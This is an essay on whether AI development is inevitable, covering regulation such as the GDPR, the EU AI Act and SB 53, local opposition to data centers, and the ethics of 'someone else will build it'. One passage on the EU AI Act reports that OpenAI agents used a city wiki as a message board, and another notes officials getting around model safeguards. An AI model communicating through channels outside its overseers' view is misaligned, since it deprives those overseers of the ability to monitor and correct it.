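Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some of this risk but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict what nuclear scientists may publish. The powers they propose are narrow, shared between countries and open to scrutiny.

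The comparison works only if someone would otherwise build superintelligence fairly soon. If not, people would live with surveillance now to prevent a danger that may be decades away. Nuclear controls are also a weaker precedent for limiting research than for limiting equipment. Few people need to enrich uranium, but many write machine-learning code, and officials would have to decide which code counts as a step toward superintelligence.

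The smaller the clusters a limit covers, the more intrusive its enforcement has to be. Inspecting a few hundred large data centers would affect some of the richest companies in the world and hardly anyone else. A rule that covered a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also affect universities and small firms. If algorithms improve until the restricted development can be done on a gaming computer, governments could enforce the same limit only by monitoring private homes.

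## What have laws and public opposition changed so far?

MIRI's treaty is only a draft, but weaker rules are already in force, and many towns have voted on whether to allow data centers. Some of these measures have changed what companies build, release or pay for. Others have produced documents and promises, which may matter later but change little by themselves. Telling which measures had an effect requires estimating what companies would have done without them, and most AI laws are too new for that. Europe's privacy law is older, so economists have had more time to study it.

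### Europe's privacy law and the missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018, two years after the European Union passed it. It gives people rights over their personal data, often requires companies to get their consent before using it, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied Android apps before and after the law took effect.

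Google doesn't publish a complete list of the apps in its Play Store, so the economists started with an outside list, looked up each app, and added any that the store suggested as similar, until the list stopped growing. They repeated the search every quarter from mid-2016 to autumn 2019 and collected data on 4.1 million apps. They counted an app as gone after the last quarter they saw it.

New apps were harder to count, because the search found only 44 percent of them in the quarter they came out. The number of launches would therefore seem to fall in the latest quarters even if nothing had changed. To correct for this, Janßen and colleagues compared apps they had found equally soon after launch, such as those found in their launch quarter in 2017 and in 2019.

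The number of available apps peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about 32 percent by the end of 2018. Launches fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, since otherwise they would have dropped only the ones that would fail. Using a model of the market, the economists estimate that the law will reduce what consumers gain from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting any privacy benefits that users don't notice.

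The study's weak point is that it has no comparison group. The GDPR covered almost every app because it applies to anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the developer is. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study also lacks a key variable, that it probably overestimates the exits, and that other changes in the Play Store may explain them better. Google was also removing apps that broke its own policies, and said it took down more than 700,000 in 2017.

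Janßen and colleagues have a partial answer, since launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies didn't apply. But Apple was tightening its own rules against copied and template-made apps around the same time, and the Apple figures cover only launches, not exits. The best direct evidence is a survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law almost certainly eliminated some apps, but the true share may be well below a third.

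The study's model of a developer's decision shows how far the result applies to AI. A developer launches a product if:

expected revenue > development cost

Suppose an app would cost $8,000 to develop and bring in $10,000. If a law adds $1,500 to the cost and cuts revenue by a tenth, the developer would spend $9,500 to earn $9,000, so they would drop the app. Now suppose a frontier model would cost $8 billion and bring in $10 billion. If compliance costs $50 million and revenue also falls by a tenth, the company would still make a profit of $950 million. Rules with fixed costs therefore stop many small products before they stop a large one.

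The GDPR is good evidence that law can change what people build, but not that paperwork can slow frontier AI development. It also reduced the number of successful new apps, which no legislator intended.

### What the AI rules can do

Lawmakers have tried to avoid this problem by reserving the strictest duties for the largest developers. The main measures differ greatly in legal force.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Largest penalty |
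|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the EU market |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None yet |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | In force since December 2, 2026 | 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
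| White House Accord | Voluntary | None |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Under way; companies must answer | Court orders, with fines for breaking them |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its provisions take effect in stages. Rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps the police, were due in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force six days before that deadline. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act will now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products follow in August 2028.

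Until then, these rules change what companies do only if they prepare early. But the delay doesn't apply to developers of frontier models. On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to inspect their models, restrict access to them and fine the companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with the most powerful models also had to answer questions about how they assess and reduce serious risks.

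More than 30 companies, most of them not already in informal talks with the AI Office, received requests, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Companies can be fined for false or misleading answers. On September 7, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents, which had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

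These changes affect what regulators know more than what companies build. The Commission would normally negotiate before ordering a recall, and a company could offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. The usefulness of the reporting duty also depends on how promptly the company reports. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it publicly, and the spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived.

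A fine alone might not deter a frontier company. At its second-quarter rate, OpenAI's revenue would be about $27 billion a year, so a 3 percent fine would be roughly $800 million. The company lost about 15 times that amount in that quarter alone. Cutting off its access to customers in 27 countries would cost it far more, but would also be more awkward for the Commission, because European businesses use the company's models.

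The transparency rules affect the products more directly. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI, and AI-generated images, sound and text must carry machine-readable marks. More than 180 organizations, including OpenAI, signed a code of practice on these marks, and OpenAI has extended its marking to audio, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. OpenAI already marked its images before the rules applied, so the law probably widened a practice the company had begun for other reasons.

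The Digital Omnibus also bans companies from offering AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Unlike a reporting duty, this ban takes products off the market. It is only days old, but an earlier case suggests what government pressure can do. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, made large numbers of sexualized images of real women. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. Within about two weeks, X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The company kept the image generator and gave up one use of it, which was worth little compared with the markets at risk.

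### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI urged the state to treat compliance with federal or European rules as sufficient.

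SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

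Most leading companies had already published safety plans, so SB 53's requirement to publish one added little, but the law also made it illegal for a company to break its own plan. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its plan by releasing a coding model without the safeguards the plan required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied it and said the plan's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness in SB 53's design, since companies write their own plans and can make them vague.

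The fines are also small. At its second-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes. Bad publicity, lawsuits and testimony from a protected employee could cost a company much more. SB 53 lets companies train and release what they like, as long as they publish a plan, follow it and report what goes wrong.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading technology executives signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. The companies promised to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press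 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no dates. In December, the six signers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted the following deadlines, which come from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
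| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These terms don't require any company to slow down or withhold a model, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety teams, and Anthropic was already working with outside evaluators, so the first two promises require more of Nvidia or SpaceX than of the companies whose agents caused trouble over the summer. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the four biggest spenders on AI, are not among the six.

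The auditors could still matter. A company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, but accountants work under the same arrangement and sometimes refuse to approve a company's books. Investors take a refusal seriously because the law requires the audit. An auditor who found a serious problem at an AI company would have no such backing unless the company agreed to publish the findings or to delay a release until it had fixed the problem.

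### The Federal Trade Commission

Voluntary safety promises carry a little legal weight. A company that publicly promises safety and doesn't deliver it may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). This is a forecast, and a company under investigation has reason to make it sound alarming.

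An earlier inquiry suggests that companies may change their products without a court order. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. By the end of November, Character.AI had stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, and OpenAI had introduced parental controls. Both companies were also facing lawsuits from parents whose children had died by suicide, so the changes can't be credited to the FTC alone.

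### Opposition to data centers

Town councils and county boards can refuse a frontier company permission for something it wants to build, which neither the FTC nor California has done. Residents object to data centers because of electricity bills, noise, water use and the loss of farmland, and rarely because of superintelligence.

Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of US data center projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025. Of that, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. Another $98 billion was blocked or delayed over the next three months. Heatmap Pro, the research service of an energy news site, counted only cancellations and found at least 25 in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Those projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, enough to run and cool more than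 3 million H100 chips.

Such totals overstate the loss, because a company that cancels a project in one town may build it in another. Developers also sometimes pursue several sites when they need only one. The computing capacity that opposition actually prevents is:

canceled capacity × (1 − share that developers rebuild elsewhere)

If developers rebuilt three-quarters of the 4.7 gigawatts elsewhere, the lasting loss would be about 1.2 gigawatts, plus whatever time the moves took. No tracker reports that share, but individual cases show that the outcomes vary:

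- **Caledonia, Wisconsin.** Microsoft dropped a planned data center in October 2025 after residents objected. It said at once that it would look for another site in the area, and it went on expanding a few miles away in Mount Pleasant.
- **Tucson, Arizona.** In August 2025, the city council unanimously refused to annex the land for a large project. The developer kept the same site, outside the city limits, and changed the cooling system to use much less water.
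- **St. Charles, Missouri.** The developer withdrew its application in August 2025, and the city then banned new data centers for a year.

The first project moved, the second changed its design, and only the third left a legal barrier in place. When one city passes a moratorium, developers go to another, as the structural view would predict. A statewide moratorium would be harder to avoid, and a national one, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would push construction abroad or stop it. Opposition has also led companies to offer communities better terms. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay the full cost of the power its data centers use and to stop asking towns for property tax breaks.

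Opposition to data centers helped decide an election in November 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity prices. The campaign was about rising bills, and data centers were a frequent target. Before the 2026 midterms, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 55 percent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. Trump still backed rapid data center construction and said the companies would make "massive contributions to communities".

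The Democrats won the midterms, and investors responded by selling technology shares. But people voted on many other issues, so the result doesn't show that the Republicans lost any particular seat because of data centers. A majority in a poll doesn't show how much voters care, either. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may still choose a candidate because of taxes or abortion. Local fights are different because a few hundred determined residents can fill a council meeting and threaten to vote out the council members.

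### Does the industry shape its regulators?

Someone who believes AI development is inevitable can read this record as proof that governments follow the industry. The EU postponed its high-risk rules just before they would have applied. California rejected the stronger of its two bills. US federal policy is to promote AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance", and Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that the government has made progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations.

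In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million, according to official records reported by The Straits Times.

The European delay also had practical causes, which the law firm CMS identifies as late technical standards and member states' slowness in creating national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, according to 高. Without the delay, companies would have had to obey rules before their details were written and, in many countries, before regulators were appointed.

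Lobbying had a clearer effect on other parts of the amendment. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, AI in machinery no longer has to satisfy both the AI Act and the separate machinery rules, after pressure from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the companies Siemens and ASML. Both companies are manufacturers that use or supply AI, not frontier developers. The same amendment gave the AI Office much greater supervisory powers, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) explains. Frontier developers would probably have removed that increase first if they had written the amendment.

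Lobbying is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI development is inevitable. If no law could change the course of AI, companies would have no reason to spend money to prevent laws. Their spending shows that they think rules could cost them something, though it doesn't show how likely the rules are. Suppose a law would cost a company $5 billion. A $25 million donation that lowers the law's chance of passing by one percentage point would save the company $50 million on average, so it would be worth making even if it nearly always made no difference.

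Lobbying by technology companies sometimes fails. In 2025, several large companies supported a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, which left California free to pass SB 53. In December, however, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so those laws could still be struck down.

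Governments have also restricted AI companies directly. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access with an age check and a form for opting out of having personal data used in training. The block cost OpenAI little because Italy was a small part of its market.

The most forceful case came from the United States, the government that most wants to win the AI race. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the order came after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the order disproportionate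 but complied, and disabled both models worldwide, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

The government lifted the order about two and a half weeks later. Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic had worked with officials on its safety systems and added a new filter to block attempts to exploit the models.

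Here a government order changed what a company released and how the product worked, against the company's wishes and within days. Officials needed no new law, treaty or chip inspections, because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on computers it controls. The same order would have been useless against a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The actual order was also easy to end, because Anthropic could add a filter. If a danger had no quick remedy, a government would have to keep a profitable model off the market for months while rivals sold theirs, which no government has yet done.

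## Does believing AI is inevitable help make it so?

Officials who think a restriction is bound to fail have little reason to propose one. An investor who expects every rival to keep spending has little reason to hold back, and neither does an engineer who expects a colleague to take any job she turns down. If enough people reason this way, AI development continues partly because they all expected it to. In 1948 Robert K. Merton, whose work on simultaneous discovery the determinists cite, named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money.

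### When an expectation fulfills itself

Some predictions, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, come true whatever anyone believes. It can be hard to tell these from predictions that come true partly because people believe them. For example, suppose that two legislatures, each with 100 members, vote on a pause in AI development.

| | Legislature A | Legislature B |
|---|---|---|
| Members who support a pause regardless | 20 | 20 |
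| Members who support it only if they expect it to pass | 40 | 10 |
| Members who oppose it regardless | 40 | 70 |
| Votes in favor if everyone expects failure | 20 | 20 |
| Votes in favor if everyone expects success | 60 | 30 |

In Legislature A, the members get whichever result they expect. In Legislature B, the pause fails whatever they expect, so a member who predicts failure is right but doesn't cause it. If everyone expects failure, both legislatures reject the pause by 80 votes to 20, and an observer who sees only the result can't tell which legislature it came from.

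Expectations can also attract money. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) draws on sociologists who found that promising a technology brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The comparison describes a "lock-in", in which investors need returns on money already spent and governments have to deliver what they promised.

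But confidence can't make a technology work. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year national project to build intelligent computers, and American companies invested heavily in AI during the same decade. The results disappointed both, and much of the funding ended.

Expecting a development can also lead people to resist it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* expect companies to automate AI research, so they want governments to develop ways to slow it. Such resistance depends on believing that action can change the outcome, since people who think powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does have no reason to act except to prepare.

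### What senators said about a pause

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped short passages from the 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three ideas kept recurring: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies serve the national interest by building it.

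William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing, four months earlier.

The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, applied the idea to a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter that asked all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two signers, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the second hearing, where Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to the Gold Rush, when everybody was trying to get to the gold and there were no rules and few law enforcers to prevent crimes.

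This prediction was correct, but it is an odd reason for a senator not to try, because senators can write the missing rules. Blumenthal had given up on a pause but still wanted regulation. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing the most advanced models should need a license from an independent body, though Congress didn't pass the proposal. Leach therefore goes too far in concluding that belief in inevitability made Blumenthal unwilling to consider slowing AI or limiting the companies' power.

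Leach also says that the technology industry dominated the hearings, but gives inconsistent figures. Leach counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants in one passage and among 21 witnesses in another, which puts their share at either 63 or 48 percent.

Textual analysis shows how people argue, but it can't by itself show what caused a policy. Blumenthal may have dismissed a pause because people in the industry had convinced him that AI was unstoppable, or because he knew how his colleagues would vote. In the second case, his belief was a result of the politics, not its cause. To find out, researchers could interview the senators and their staff. They could also run an experiment, giving some legislators evidence that a pause could work and comparing their support for one with that of legislators who hadn't seen the evidence.

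### How executives and critics describe the future

Barkett did a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's has about 1,000 words and Amodei's about 10,000. Barkett analyzed how each author presents AI and its risks, then compared them and found four things that both do:

- They disclaim the role of prophet, or at least admit some doubt, and then make sweeping predictions.
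- They present AGI as the next stage of human progress.
- They mention risks without letting them change the conclusion.
- They make AI companies seem necessary without discussing the companies' commercial interests.

Altman, for example, sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked". Barkett thinks this makes a series of decisions sound like a fact of nature. But Altman also writes that "compute, energy, and human will" pave the way to the future he describes, which leaves room for choice. When Amodei writes that humanity "was already headed" somewhere, he is referring to democracy and the rule of law, and he qualifies the remark with "If not inevitably".

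Barkett argues that competitors usually try to sound different, so the similarity probably reflects their companies' position more than the two men's personalities. Barkett also partly accepts a simpler explanation, that talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high and talk of helping humanity makes regulators friendlier. Two essays aren't enough to tell which explanation matters more, and Barkett acknowledges that a close reading doesn't show whether the essays persuaded anyone. Amodei's essays of autumn 2026 also complicate the argument. He still rejects a halt as infeasible, but he asks for a legal limit on the pace of development, so leading an AI company evidently doesn't force anyone to defend the present pace.

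Critics of the industry can sound deterministic too. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto from each of three groups: people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, people who want to speed up its development, and scholars who study the harm it does now. They compared how each manifesto describes the future, society, the role of science, and how much people can change.

| Manifesto | What its authors expect | What they think could change it |
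|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligence wipes out humanity | A worldwide "off switch" for AI development |
| Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Technology and free markets bring abundance | Regulation and pessimism, which would hold it back |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), research philosophy (2022) | AI deepens existing inequality | Communities that help design technology or refuse it |

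Oldenburg and Papyshev find a kind of determinism in all three, although DAIR explicitly rejects it. They use the word too broadly. MIRI wants governments to halt development, so it must think policy can change the result.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's more useful finding is that each group allows for only one remedy. A reader who accepts MIRI's warning but considers a worldwide halt impossible may decide that nothing else is worth trying. The AI Now Institute similarly complains that both doomsday and utopian predictions treat people as "passive witnesses" to technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know whether or how these ideas reach policymakers.

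### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

A private email gives more direct evidence that believing AI is inevitable can lead people to act. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December, they and several others founded OpenAI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years later, Google hurried to bring out a rival. Altman was trying to win Musk's support, so he may not have given all his reasons. But if he meant what he wrote, his belief that nobody could stop AI helped create a company that sped up its development.

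The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same, and most people wouldn't take it seriously from him.

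Governments use the argument too. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, reports that the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond used it to defend arms sales. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) replies that the sales often leave the victims of the buying regimes worse off than they would have been without the sales.

The excuse treats three separate questions as one: whether refusing would change the outcome, whether it would change the timing, and whether the person is responsible either way.

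One engineer who refuses to work on AI will almost never determine whether anyone builds it. But people often mistake a small effect for no effect. In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, yet the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch across all the villagers. By the same reasoning, an engineer who does a thousandth of the work on a dangerous model is responsible for a small share of the danger.

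The example doesn't completely answer the excuse, because a replacement might take the same bean. But the replacement may be making the same excuse. Suppose only two engineers can do a certain job. The first accepts it because she expects the second to take it if she doesn't, and he would take it for the same reason. Each is right about the other, yet if both refused, nobody would do the work.

Glover rejects the test "What if everyone did that?" because acting as everyone ought to act can lead to disaster when others don't. A country that disarmed on this principle while its enemies kept their weapons might not survive. An engineer who wants her refusal to matter therefore has to influence what other engineers expect and do.

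She can do so in several ways. If she refuses on principle, some colleagues may think less of the work, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. She can also take a more useful job. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Sometimes the effects build on themselves, which he calls a spiral. For example, when people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too, and when a small party gains votes, more people think it can win and vote for it next time.

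Opposition to data centers could spread in this way. The AI Now Institute credits community activism with pauses in construction in the Netherlands and Chile, and residents elsewhere may be more willing to try once they know someone has succeeded. But as Glover warns, people usually can't tell in advance where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow. He also admits that side effects can favor taking the job. A little-known scientist with a family to support and no other offers might do more harm than good by refusing.

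Even when someone else would do the work, they might do it later or less well. If an engineer contributes one five-hundredth of a project's progress and her replacement would be 90 percent as productive, her refusal would reduce the project's progress by 0.02 percent, or a little under two hours a year. If all 500 engineers refused and the company found equally good replacements, progress would fall by 10 percent, or more than a month a year. In practice, 500 people would be much harder to replace than one.

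A few researchers may matter far more than this. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly added $500 million after he said no. Meta probably wouldn't have offered so much if someone equally good would do the job for less. But the offer shows what he was worth to Meta, which is different from what he was worth to AI as a whole. When a researcher changes companies, the company he joins speeds up, but the one he leaves may slow down.

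Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he thinks taking the job isn't wrong if it makes nothing worse, side effects included. He contrasts this with a principle he takes from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that people who insist on avoiding wrongdoing themselves may leave others to suffer the consequences. He can still admire someone who refuses the job, because a mistaken decision can show good character.

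Drago is stricter, comparing "The incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders." MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, says every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. This allows for other considerations, such as what a person agrees to take part in.

Being replaceable affects how much good an engineer would do by refusing to build AI, but an engineer who builds it has still done the work. A surgeon who saves a patient deserves thanks even if another surgeon was on duty. Likewise, an engineer who takes credit for the diseases AI helps cure can't disown the harm it does by saying that someone else would have built it.

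### Recruiting people to build the inevitable

In Drago's view, people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. Yet the founders of Mechanize argued that the future of AI is already written while they were hiring engineers to bring about full automation. Drago compares them to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet urging workers to revolt, and to John Calvin, who taught that God had already decided who would be saved but preached constantly.

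But people can hasten something that will happen anyway. Everyone dies, but poison and medicine can change when. Marx himself wrote in *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Mechanize's founders likewise say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it, so their recruiting is consistent with their theory.

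This reply makes it harder to use inevitability as an excuse. If engineers can hasten automation, they are partly responsible for its arriving early and have to defend that on its merits. Mechanize's founders try to do this by arguing that full automation is desirable. Yet one of them, Matthew Barnett, guessed in 2025 that there was roughly a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages would fall below what people need to survive. He thinks people could live on investments and government support instead, but hastening automation leaves governments less time to arrange that support.

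The founders' theory could be true even though they have an interest in hiring, but that interest gives a job applicant reason to check the theory elsewhere, especially since people who believe it may help make it true.

### The danger of overrating control

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that they can stop something when they can't. After the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American atomic bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. The United States had drastically cut its conventional forces while it relied on its atomic monopoly. It began to rebuild them in 1950, partly because it had lost the monopoly.

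A government that relied too heavily on an AI treaty could make a similar mistake. It might put off helping people who lose their jobs, or protecting power grids against AI-assisted hackers, because it expected the treaty to prevent both problems. If the treaty collapsed after five years, the government would have lost five years of preparation. A failed ban could also put the least careful developers ahead, since the most careful would probably have obeyed it. It would also make voters more skeptical of the next attempt.

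Governments can work on a limit on AI development and prepare for its failure at the same time, and most of the preparations would be useful either way. But the two efforts compete for money and attention, and visible preparations for failure can make others doubt that the limit will hold. Emergency support for a bank can have a similar effect. In September 2007, depositors rushed to withdraw their savings from the British bank Northern Rock after news broke that it had asked for such support. The run ended only after the government guaranteed their money.

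## What is the expected payoff of trying to intervene?

Someone who thinks AI development is probably unstoppable may still have good reason to try to change it. If billions of lives depend on how AI turns out, even a small chance of improving the result could be worth a lot of effort. Similarly, a patient with a fatal disease may sensibly take a drug that works one time in twenty, if it is cheap and has mild side effects.

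The expected payoff of an attempt is:

expected payoff = (o × d × V) − C − B

- **o** is the chance that the outcome is still open, meaning that something people could realistically do would change it.
- **d** is how much the attempt raises the chance of success if the outcome is open.
- **V** is the value of success.
- **C** is the cost, including whatever the same money and time could have achieved elsewhere.
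- **B** is the expected harm of backfiring, or the chance of each bad side effect multiplied by the damage it would do.

For a determinist who is 95 percent sure that nobody can change the outcome, o is 0.05, so the first term is a twentieth of what it would be if the outcome were certainly open. It would be zero only if the determinist were completely certain, and the history of restraint is too mixed to justify that.

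However, large stakes alone don't justify trying, because they also make a backfire more harmful. V can even be negative. Some people who have studied the question think that successfully delaying AI for a long time would do more harm than good.

### What a year of delay might cost and save

About 60 million people die each year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the figure as 170,000 a day. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost 6 million lives. The delay would save as many lives as it cost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by:

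6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

By this calculation, a year that lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would be worthwhile, because it would save 8 million lives on average. The table starts with a reduction from 10 percent to 9.8 percent and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lives saved by lower risk, on average | Lives lost by waiting | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
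| Starting case | 16 million | 6 million | +10 million |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 16 million | 30 million | −14 million |
| The delay cuts the risk by only 0.05 points | 4 million | 6 million | −2 million |
| A less careful developer takes the lead, and the risk rises by 0.1 points | −8 million | 6 million | −14 million |
| 80 billion future people also count | 176 million | 6 million | +170 million |

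Three of the changes reverse the answer, and the fourth makes the case for it overwhelming. People disagree about all four. Nobody has measured how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, and it might not reduce it at all if companies spent the year secretly making models more capable.

A tenth may also be too low an estimate of the share of deaths that AI would prevent. A delay postpones every later benefit as well as the first ones, so the estimate should reflect the share that AI would eventually prevent. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases should use a much higher figure. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to break even.

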